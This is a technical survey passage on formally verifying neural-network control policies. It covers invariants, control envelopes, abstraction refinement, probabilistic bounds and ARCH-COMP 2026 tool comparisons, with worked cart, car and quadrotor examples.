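A person can derive an invariant from the physics instead of learning it, and use an automatic tool only to verify the network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* for a car on a single-lane highway, where a neural network chooses whether to brake, idle or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems. A person writes the model and guides the proof, and the software checks each step.

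In their model, the car ahead may change its acceleration at any moment within physical limits. The network's car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least b, while the car ahead can brake at up to c. The main part of the invariant is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2c),

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the network's car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. If both drive at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², they need 40 m and 25 m to stop, so the gap between them must be more than 15 m.

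Prebet and colleagues then proved the safety of a **control envelope**, a rule for which actions are permitted in which states. The envelope always permits braking. It permits idling only if the car could continue at its current speed for T seconds and still stop in time. With T = 1 second, that raises the required gap in the example from 15 to 35 m. Accelerating requires an even larger gap. The proof shows that any sequence of permitted actions preserves the invariant, for all values of the constants.

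The last step is to check that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. This check involves only one pass through the network and doesn't model motion. A tool called NCubeV searches for a state in the invariant where the network chooses a forbidden action. If there is none, the envelope's unlimited-time guarantee also holds for the network, by a theorem in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024).

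The cart example shows why, with [−0.3, 0.3] as the invariant. A push moves the cart by at most 0.1, so the envelope can permit any correction u that puts x + u in [−0.2, 0.2]. The policy u = −0.5x passes this check because x + u = 0.5x stays within ±0.15. Any other policy that passes also keeps the cart within ±0.3 forever, so an analyst only has to repeat this check after retraining.

The check for the car involves squared speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. So NCubeV bounds the squares above and below with piecewise linear functions, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and uses an SMT solver to check exactly whether each apparent counterexample is real.

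Prebet and colleagues first found that the supplied simulator did not match its written specification. The "brake" action of the supplied agents lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. They trained new networks that control the acceleration directly. Both failed the check:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
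| Regions with forbidden actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them all | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from these regions, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking would have avoided every crash. Prebet and colleagues attribute its failures partly to the simulator, where cars ahead rarely brake hard. In a separate test where cars ahead did brake hard, the network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. It never crashed when a monitor replaced forbidden actions with braking.

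The second network was trained with frequent emergency braking by the vehicle ahead. It then completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the verifier still found thousands of dangerous regions. In 221 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the car still crashed when the network controlled it.

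Teuber and colleagues had more success with networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. An earlier study had proved an envelope safe for this task. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory. Two of the eight networks they tested were proved safe when the other aircraft flies level, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, including one that reversed earlier advice to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The guarantee for the two safe networks doesn't cover moments when the system reports no conflict, and both had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

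### What an unlimited horizon costs

The policy has to behave acceptably in every state in the invariant, including states it would never reach from its actual start, so a network can fail the check and still be safe in use. It can also fail because the envelope is too strict, since a forbidden action leads to a crash only if the other driver then responds in nearly the worst possible way.

Covering so many states also limits the size of network that can be verified. The aircraft networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Robustness verifiers handle far larger networks, but each of their proofs covers only a tiny part of the input space.

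The assumptions have to last as long as the guarantee. A disturbance limit that is plausible for five seconds must hold for the whole deployment. In the car proof, the brakes must always deliver at least b, even after years of wear.

If a search for a certificate fails, the system may still be safe. A counterexample refutes one candidate, but the system may never reach harm from that state, as when the candidate |x| − 0.3 failed for the cart. Ratschan (2017) proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that every robustly safe ordinary differential equation, meaning one that stays safe under small changes, has a barrier certificate. So if no certificate of any form existed, the system would be unsafe or a small change could make it unsafe. But a search covers only the functions that its learner can represent, and it may run out of time. Ratschan's proof does construct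 a certificate, but from a reachable set, which the analyst could not compute.

Past searches also suggest that failing to find a certificate is weak evidence that none exists. Cao and colleagues found certificates for 8 of 10 systems that an earlier study of language models had listed as unsolved, and older tools solved two problems that LLM2Cert could not.

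## How does abstraction replace the system with a finite model?

A search for a certificate succeeds only if a person or program proposes the right function. Abstraction avoids this step. The analyst divides the states into finitely many groups, computes which groups the loop can move between in one step, and has a computer search the resulting graph.

An **abstraction** is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original, and perhaps more. Each of its **abstract states** stands for many concrete ones. When the concrete state is a list of numbers, the abstract states are usually boxes in a grid, called **cells**. The abstraction has a transition from cell s to cell t if some state in s can move to a state in t in one step.

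### The cart in four cells

The cart moves by x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, and starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Dividing this interval into cells of width 0.5 gives four abstract states. Halving a cell's end points and widening the resulting interval by 0.1 on each side gives the values of x the cart can reach from that cell in one step.

| Cell | Possible positions one step later | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
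| [−1, −0.5] | [−0.6, −0.15] | to itself and [−0.5, 0] |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−0.35, 0.1] | to itself and [0, 0.5] |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.35] | to itself and [−0.5, 0] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.15, 0.6] | to itself and [0, 0.5] |

For a neural policy, the tool fills in each cell's row by propagating that cell forward one step and recording every cell the result touches. Loose bounds add transitions that no concrete state can make, but they never omit a real one.

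The remaining step is a graph search. No cell leads outside [−1, 1], so the cart never leaves that interval. The two middle cells lead only to themselves and each other, so [−0.5, 0.5] is an invariant, which the search finds without anyone proposing it. A long horizon takes little extra computation because the search visits only finitely many cells.

With a finite graph, a model checker can also check requirements more complicated than avoiding a set of states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room during a meeting, and must visit the break room at least once. A small automaton tracks which parts of the requirement the robot has fulfilled, and the model checker searches all combinations of system state and automaton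 state. This combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026).

### Why safety carries over

The link between system and abstraction is a **simulation relation**. It pairs concrete states with abstract ones, here each position with its cell, and must satisfy three conditions:

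1. Every concrete starting state has an abstract starting state as a partner.
2. If x and s are partners and the loop can move from x to x', the abstraction has a transition from s to some partner of x'.
3. If x is unsafe, so are all its partners.

Suppose the loop has a run x₀, x₁, ..., xₖ that ends in an unsafe state. The first condition gives a partner s₀ for x₀. The second gives a transition from s₀ to a partner s₁ of x₁, then one to s₂, and so on up to sₖ. By the third condition, sₖ is unsafe. So every harmful run of the system has a matching harmful run in the abstraction. If an exhaustive search of the abstraction finds no harmful run, the system has none either.

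The converse fails. Suppose that from step 2 onwards the cart must stay less than 0.5 from its mark. The cart meets this requirement, since the exact radius at step 2 is 0.4. But the cell [0.5, 1] has a transition to itself, so the abstraction allows the cart to stay there forever.

That transition is real, because a cart at 0.9 can move to 0.55. But to stay in the cell for another step, the cart would have to be at 0.8 or beyond, and after one step it is at 0.6 at most. The abstraction doesn't record where in the cell the cart arrived, so it allows both steps in a row, even though the cart can't take them in a row. Researchers call a run that is possible only in the abstraction **spurious**.

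### Refinement from a false alarm

Smaller cells reduce spurious behaviour, but shrinking all of them is wasteful. **Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement** uses each false alarm to decide where to cut:

1. Search the abstraction for a run to the unsafe set. If there is none, report "verified".
2. Replay the run on the original model, keeping only the concrete states that follow it from cell to cell. If any of them reach the unsafe set, report "falsified".
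3. Otherwise, find the cell where the last of them drop out, split it, and return to step 1.

For the cart, the search returns a run that stays in [0.5, 1] for two steps. The replay starts with the whole cell. After one step, the states still in the cell are those in [0.5, 0.6], and from there the cart can only move to [0.15, 0.4], so the run is spurious. Any cut between 0.6 and 0.8 separates the states that can arrive in the cell, which lie at or below 0.6, from those that can remain in it, which lie at or above 0.8.

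Cutting the old cell at 0.7 gives [0.7, 1], which leads to [0.25, 0.6], and [0.5, 0.7], which leads to [0.15, 0.45]. Neither part has a transition to itself, and the lower part leads only to [0, 0.5], so the cart leaves the old cell within two steps. With the same cut on the negative side, six cells are enough to prove the requirement. A cut at 0.9 would not have helped, because [0.5, 0.9] leads to [0.15, 0.55] and so keeps its transition to itself.

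Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced the method for hardware and software in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) and tested it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. In a finite system, the refinement loop must end because no cell can become smaller than a single state. With real-valued states, the loop may keep splitting cells forever.

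Designers can also build the policy around the cells. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues train a policy on abstract states and use counterexamples to refine those states during training. If a policy takes the same action throughout a cell, the verifier doesn't need to bound its neurons there. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes one such type of controller, which performs as well as ordinary neural policies on difficult tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid.

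### When the disturbance has probabilities

The analysis so far has put bounds on disturbances but has not assigned them probabilities. If a random disturbance is unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, nearly every state is reachable, so the useful question is how likely harm is.

The standard finite model for this is a **Markov decision process**, in which each state has one or more choices and each choice determines the probability of every possible next state. States in the same cell of an abstraction can have different probabilities, so an **interval Markov decision process** gives each transition a range of probabilities. Suppose the push on the cart is uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1. A cart at 1 has a 50% chance of still being at 0.5 or beyond after one step, while a cart anywhere below 0.8 has no chance. The transition from [0.5, 1] to itself therefore gets the interval [0, 0.5].

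To bound the risk, imagine an adversary who picks the probabilities anew at every step, as long as each lies in its interval and they add up to 1. Let V(k, s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from cell s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other cell, V(0, s) = 0 and

V(k+1, s) = max over choices, max over admissible p of Σ p(t)·V(k, t),

where the sum runs over all cells t. This is **robust value iteration**. When the policy is already fixed, the choices don't belong to the agent. They stand for the different parts of a cell in which the true state might lie.

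The maximum over p is easy to compute by assigning every successor its minimum probability, then distributing the remainder from the most dangerous successor down, filling each to its upper limit. Suppose three successors have values 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.8]. The minimums add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the first successor gets 0.2, which brings it to its limit, and the second gets the rest. The worst probabilities are therefore 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the bound is 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35.

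In the four-cell abstraction, the upper bound on the probability that the cart is still in [0.5, 1] after two steps is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The cut at 0.7 lowers the bound to 0, which is the true probability. Spurious behaviour that would cause a false alarm in a worst-case analysis instead raises the risk estimate in this probabilistic one.

Intervals can add spurious behaviour of their own. In an example from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025), the disturbance falls into one of five equally likely ranges, one of which always takes the system into cell 5 or cell 6, so the chance of landing in one of those cells is at least 1/5. But neither cell is certain to receive any of that probability, so both intervals start at 0, and the adversary may assign zero probability to both. Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this by assigning the probability of 1/5 to the pair and letting the adversary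 choose only between its members. They prove that the resulting bounds are at least as tight as those from intervals.

### A neural policy that acts at random

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applies interval abstraction to neural policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities the network computes from the state. In the cruise-control test, the car ahead drives at a constant 28 m/s, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons decides whether the car behind speeds up or slows down at 1 m/s². The car behind starts 3 to 10 metres back at 26 to 32 m/s, and the harmful outcome is a collision with the car ahead.

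The tool begins with the starting set as one region and explores outwards. In each region, a mixed-integer solver bounds the network's score for each action, and the tool converts these into bounds on each action's probability. For example, if two actions have scores in [1, 2] and [0, 1], the first action's probability is at most 0.88, when the scores are 2 and 0, and at least 0.5, when both are 1. If the gap between these bounds exceeds a chosen threshold, the tool splits the region. Otherwise it computes where each action leads and continues from there.

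Bacci and Parker tried different region shapes and thresholds for a horizon of seven steps. The tool can save time by merging a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

| Region shape | Threshold | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on crash probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Boxes | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
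| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |

The policy and the car are the same in every row, so most of the 0.62 comes from the coarse abstraction. The method gives no lower bound, so it is unclear how much of the 0.031 is real risk. A loose bound can greatly overstate the risk. In a simpler test, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With merging, boxes gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, while octagons proved in about the same time that failure is impossible.

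Seven steps is a short horizon. Bacci and Parker limited each run to three hours, and the horizons they report were typically the longest they could analyze within that limit. Building the abstraction took most of that time.

An ordinary Markov decision process, without intervals, is enough for some kinds of randomness, such as when an action fails with the same known probability everywhere. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such a model. Its maximum probability of failure is again an upper bound on the real probability.

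### Predicates for states that are not numbers

A grid requires numbers, but parts of an agent's state may not be numerical. For example, a warehouse robot's state may include which room it is in and which parcels it carries, and there is no value halfway between two rooms. A software agent's files and permissions are similar.

**Predicate abstraction** uses a fixed list of true-or-false conditions, called predicates, and groups together states that satisfy the same ones. With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however many concrete states the system has.

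Suppose a robot starts at its depot with a full battery of 100 units, and each move between the depot and the shelves uses 10. Under its policy, the robot leaves the depot if the battery holds at least 30 units and recharges otherwise. At the shelves, it always returns. Harm means an empty battery. The abstraction uses two predicates, "at the depot" and "battery empty". Its abstract state "at the shelves, battery not empty" includes a robot with 10 units, which would run out on the way back, so the abstraction contains a run that ends in harm.

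The run is spurious, since the robot always reaches the shelves with at least 20 units. Adding the predicate "at least 20 units" removes the run and proves safety. The proof depends on the policy, because a robot that set out with 20 units would come back with none.

For a neural policy, a solver checks each possible transition by searching for a state with one set of predicate values where the network picks a certain action and that action leads to another set of values. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced this approach in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), it did better on planning problems than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy. According to the review, it also requires access to the network's weights, a formal model of the task, and a person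 to supply the predicates.

Refinement can automate the last of these tasks by adding predicates after each spurious run. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) present a tool that does this. They compared it with an encoding of the same problems for nuXmv, a leading model checker, and only their tool proved any policies safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends the method to probabilistic systems.

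### What the cells cost

Even a coarse grid of ten cells per dimension has 10¹² cells for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Storing one bit per cell would take 125 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. Grids for value functions grow in the same way.

Interval models need even more memory, since they can require a lower and an upper probability for every pair of cells. With κ cells in each of n dimensions, that makes 2κ²ⁿ numbers for each action. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) calculates that a linear system with seven variables and only eight cells per dimension would need 70.4 terabytes.

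Storing the probabilities for each dimension separately reduced the memory needed to 2.3 gigabytes. If the noise in each dimension is independent, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities of landing in its slice of each dimension. This takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action, where n is the number of dimensions and κ is the number of slices in each. After about four hours, the computation gave a probability of at least 0.95, averaged over the starting cells, that the system stays safe for ten steps.

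The saving removes the square, but the number of cells still grows exponentially. For the quadrotor grid, it would leave 2.4 × 10¹⁴ numbers per action, or almost two petabytes at eight bytes each. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot with four state variables. Its model, with 810,000 cells, took 3.4 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for the ordinary interval model.

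Precision takes a lot of memory even in two dimensions. In a car-parking problem, Mathiesen and colleagues measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success over 100 steps. Increasing the number of cells from 2,500 to 360,000 narrowed the gap from 0.020 to 0.0014 but raised memory use from 36 megabytes to 59 gigabytes.

Abate recommends finite abstractions only where they are appropriate. Certificates don't require dividing the state space into cells, but Mathiesen and colleagues note that certificates tend to give looser bounds for stochastic systems.

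**Adaptive partitions** use small cells only where they help, as the cut at 0.7 did. If only three of 12 variables affect the danger, dividing each of those three into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells. Each cell then spans the full range of the other nine variables, so this reduction works only if those nine have little influence. Adaptive cells are also hard to combine with Mathiesen and colleagues' method of storing each dimension separately, because it relies on a regular grid.

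**Compositional methods** divide the system into parts and build an abstraction of each. Four parts with three variables each need 4 × 10³ cells instead of 10¹². The difficulty lies in how the parts affect one another. Suppose two carts are linked by a spring-like coupling of strength c:

x' = 0.5x + cy + w and y' = 0.5y + cx + v, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and |v| ≤ 0.1.

An analyst can study each cart alone and treat the other's influence as an extra disturbance. If both carts are within r of their marks, each cart's distance from its mark at the next step is at most 0.5r + cr + 0.1. For c = 0.3, this bound is no more than r when r ≥ 0.5, so if both carts start within 0.5 of their marks, they stay within 0.5. For c ≥ 0.5, the bound exceeds r for every r. A requirement that the parts influence each other weakly enough is called a **small-gain condition**.

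This condition can fail even when the system stays bounded. Let c be 0.5 in the first equation and −0.5 in the second. Without pushes, each step turns the point (x, y) by 45° and multiplies its distance from the origin by about 0.71, so the carts remain bounded. The separate analysis cannot show this because it uses only the size of each influence, not its sign. **Dissipativity** arguments can cover such cases by tracking an energy-like quantity across the parts. Here that quantity is x² + y², which halves at every step without pushes.

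Nazeri and colleagues note that the benefit of compositional methods depends on the size of the parts, the conditions on their connections, and the requirements the method can combine. A neural policy can make a system hard to divide because a single network often takes all the state variables as input, and each action then depends on every part.

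## How large a system can today's tools bound, and how tightly?

Tools that propagate sets can handle more state variables than grid-based tools can, and ARCH-COMP is the best evidence of how many. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach were tested on its 12 problems, using the same server with 64 processor cores and almost a terabyte of memory.

### The 2026 competition

The policies are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers each, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The policy with the most inputs and outputs, 12 and 6, flies a simplified airplane. The horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, during which the policy acts between 10 and 500 times. By contrast, the verifiers in VNN-COMP, which analyse a single pass through a network, handled a network with 138 million parameters.

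Some problems come with several policies or starting conditions, which makes 23 instances in total.

| Tool | Instances reported | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The entry for immrax is a range because Sasaki and colleagues mark the tool's attitude-control result as falsified in their table but describe it as verified in the text.

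Together the tools settled 21 of the 23 instances as specified, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. They did not settle spacecraft docking or CartPole (a pole on a cart). One of CORA's 14 proofs is for CartPole, but it covers only a smaller starting set than specified.

The total overstates what the tools can do, because eight of the 23 instances are variants of the aircraft-advisory problem, and CORA and CROWN-Reach settled each of those in under half a second. The version they solved is also easier than the original, which lets the pilot choose among up to three accelerations at each of ten steps, for up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. In the easier version, the pilot follows a fixed rule. A proof for that rule does not cover every sequence, since a different choice at one step can change the network's later advice.

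The running times do not include the work of finding good settings. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every problem. JuliaReach's developers chose an error tolerance and two polynomial degrees for each problem, and often how to divide the starting set. Anyone analyzing a new system would have to find such settings first.

The verdicts have barely changed in two years. The 12 problems have been the same since 2024, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) counted one more verified instance in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026, the returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on one TORA policy and from 40 to 14 minutes on a double pendulum. Part of this gain may only reverse an earlier slowdown, since changes to the Julia compiler had made the old code slower.

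One way to bound harder problems is to give up soundness. GoTube, a statistical tool that took part in ARCH-COMP 2024, solves optimization problems to build a tube around all runs from a ball of starting states, but the tube is guaranteed only up to a chosen confidence level. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, GoTube does not accumulate errors from step to step, so it can handle wider starting sets and much longer horizons. A "verified" result from GoTube is weaker than one from a sound tool, because the tube may miss a reachable state.

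### Five telling cases

Brackets show how many parts a tool divided the starting set into, where Sasaki and colleagues report that number. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Problem | State variables | Policy decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU policy | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
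| Double pendulum, "less robust" policy | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | unknown |
| Docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |

The quadrotor is the largest system for which any tool produced a proof. Each coordinate of its position and velocity starts anywhere within ±0.4, and the quadrotor must bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The specification covers only altitude, so a quadrotor that drifted sideways into a wall could still meet it. CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour.

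JuliaReach could prove the property only for starts within ±0.004, and that proof took 10 seconds. This range is 100 times narrower than the full starting set in each of six dimensions, so it covers one trillionth of the volume. At 10 seconds per box, covering the full set with boxes of that size would take about 300,000 years. A better way of representing sets can close a gap this large, but more computing power can't. Much of the difference probably arises because JuliaReach converts between two set representations in every control period.

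The tools rank in the opposite order on the double pendulum, so no tool is best on every problem. CORA could not verify this system, although it has only four state variables, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded after splitting the starting set.

**Docking** looks easy, with four state variables and linear equations of motion, but nobody has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues blame its specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, which limits the spacecraft's speed to

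0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

That may not be the only reason, since CORA's computed set also explodes. The starting set also makes the property harder to prove. At its nearest corner, the distance is about 99, so the speed limit is 0.403, and the set allows speeds of up to 0.396 there, which leaves a margin of less than 2% before the policy has acted. JuliaReach proved the property in 7 seconds when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198.

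**CartPole** is hard because the policy makes so many decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. The cart's position and the pole's angle may each start anywhere within ±0.1, but must be within 0.001 of zero for the last two seconds. The computed set must therefore shrink by a factor of 100 while errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. Even with each side of the starting set cut to 40% of its original length, CORA needed almost four minutes.

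**The airplane** result is weak evidence of how large a system the tools can bound, even though the airplane has as many state variables as the quadrotor and twice as many control outputs. The policy violates its specification, and JuliaReach's developers found a violation within seven control periods in a run that started with every variable at its highest allowed value. That run followed a single point, so they did not have to propagate a wide set.

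### CLIPPER and the discrete-time results

CLIPPER, the tool that applies branch and bound to the whole unrolled loop, did not take part in the competition. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 instances from the 2025 edition, after replacing the differential equations with stepwise approximations. When an instance's specification failed in the stepwise model, they counted the instance as solved if the tool computed a reachable set.

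| Tool | Solved (of 12) | Proofs (of 8 true specifications) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CLIPPER solved two instances that CORA did not, attitude control and the airplane. Only the attitude control specification is true, so CLIPPER's lead over CORA shrinks to one proof when false specifications are excluded. For the airplane, the tools had to enclose all runs rather than find one that violates the specification. CLIPPER did this in 15 seconds and immrax in 61, while CORA and CROWN-Reach failed.

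OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the loop as a mixed-integer program, could not run on eight of the instances. Seven have policies with sigmoid or tanh activations, which the encoding does not support, and the eighth, the airplane, made the program too large. Both tools succeeded on the unicycle, where OvertPoly took 66 minutes and OVERTVerify took 4.5 hours, compared with 79 seconds for CLIPPER and 13 seconds for CORA.

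Akinwande and colleagues also compared the volumes of the final sets, which measure tightness more directly than verdicts do. CORA's set was the smallest on six instances, CLIPPER's on two, and immrax's and CROWN-Reach's on one each. This comparison ranks the tools but does not measure how much larger the smallest set is than the true one.

These results shouldn't be added to those of the competition, because the equations differ. The stepwise method, called forward Euler, assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. Applied to a weight on a frictionless spring with steps of δ seconds, it multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 + δ²) at each step. Ten half-second steps triple a swing that would really stay constant. Two of the TORA policies control a cart on such a spring with these same steps, which helps explain why their specifications fail only in the stepwise model.

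The time step listed for the third TORA policy casts doubt on the comparison. Akinwande and colleagues give it as one second, which would multiply the swing by about 1.4 at each step. From every allowed start, the cart would then leave its permitted range of ±2 at the third step, whatever the policy did. Yet CLIPPER and four other tools certified this instance, so they presumably analysed a version with shorter steps.

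The tools also differ between continuous and discrete time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code. They ran CORA on cruise control with a less precise setting than its developers use, because the usual one made it crash. CORA proved the quadrotor and attitude-control specifications in continuous time but neither in discrete time, where no tool solved the quadrotor.

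### What drives the cost

**The width of the starting set** matters because nonlinear functions are harder to enclose on wide sets. A tool can always split the starting set, but the number of parts multiplies with each dimension it splits. CROWN-Reach kept that number manageable for the quadrotor by splitting only four of the six variables that have a range, mostly the positions.

**The number of decisions** matters because each pass around the loop makes the bound looser. If the true set keeps its width but each pass widens the computed set by 1%, the computed set is 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 passes and 145 times as wide after CartPole's 500. A horizon in seconds is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since docking lasts 40 seconds but takes only 40 decisions.

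**The number of state variables** increases both the number of parts and the computation each operation takes. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA failed on the airplane and attitude control in discrete time, since the mathematical objects it uses grow with both the state and the network. But CORA was able to handle the quadrotor's 12 variables in continuous time, and it has failed on docking, which has only four.

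Network size has mattered less than one might expect. In the competition's problems, most of the looseness in the bounds comes from the environment model. This may only reflect the choice of problems, because nobody has tested these tools on large policies there. Even so, network size alone cannot explain the gap between 1,000 neurons in a closed loop and millions of parameters in a single pass.

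**The margin** between the true reachable set and the unsafe set can matter more than all of these factors. In the unicycle problem, simulations reach the target only at the last moment, so JuliaReach needed high precision and 21 parts to prove that the last reachable set lies inside the target. With a wide margin, a loose bound is enough. System designers can sometimes create a wide margin by making the policy more cautious, which may take less work than improving the tool.

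### Limits from theory

No algorithm can answer every reachability question about hybrid systems. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995) that this is true even of systems with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch.

Proofs of this kind use the system's dynamics to simulate a computer. For example, a state variable can store the number n as x = 2⁻ⁿ. Halving x adds one to n, doubling x subtracts one, and n is zero exactly when x = 1. Two such counters and a finite list of instructions can run any computer program. If the unsafe set consists of the states in which the program has stopped, an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A ReLU network can carry out all these operations, so the result also applies to loops with neural policies.

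The construction needs unlimited time and perfect precision. With an error of 0.1 in x, n = 2 and n = 3 could no longer be told apart, because they are stored as 0.25 and 0.125. For a fixed number of steps, a ReLU policy in an environment built from linear pieces gives a finite mixed-integer program, which a solver can always settle given enough time, so the obstacle for short horizons is the amount of computation required.

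Sasaki and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because 3-SAT puzzles can be encoded as networks, and it is in NP because a single pass through the network can confirm a violation once someone has found it. No comparably short proof is known for the absence of violations. The competition results show a similar asymmetry. CORA and CROWN-Reach falsified most of the unsafe aircraft instances in well under a tenth of a second, while some proofs took minutes or an hour.

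NP-hardness means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which remains an open problem. To prove stronger lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Results that network verification must take exponential time are no longer supported if they rely on that hypothesis, but NP-hardness does not depend on it.

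The refutation doesn't automatically make verifiers faster. The new 3-SAT algorithms take less than exponential time, but none is known to run in polynomial time, and one that did would prove that P = NP. To use one, a tool would first have to translate the network and its arithmetic into a 3-SAT formula. If a network with n neurons became a formula with n² variables, the translation could cancel the speedup.

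### Training a policy to be verifiable

The tools so far take the policy as given. An alternative is to train a policy whose bounds are tight. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns alongside a second network, the **critic**, that estimates the total future reward of each action. Their method repeats four steps:

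1. Surround the observed state with a box of radius ε, which stands for every error the sensors might make.
2. Propagate the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible actions.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of that set and record the reward.
4. Adjust the policy so that the critic rates the central action higher and the set of actions becomes narrower.

In the simpler of two versions, with a single action, step 4 increases

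Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·ln(width of the action set),

where Q is the critic's estimate, s the state, c the central action and η a weight that the designer chooses. Because of the logarithm, halving a narrow set earns as much as halving a wide one, so training keeps up the pressure as the sets shrink. The other version also penalises the spread of the critic's estimates across the set.

The competition's navigation problem tests this method. A robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The problem includes two policies of the same size, one trained the ordinary way and the other with set-based training.

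| Tool | Ordinary policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
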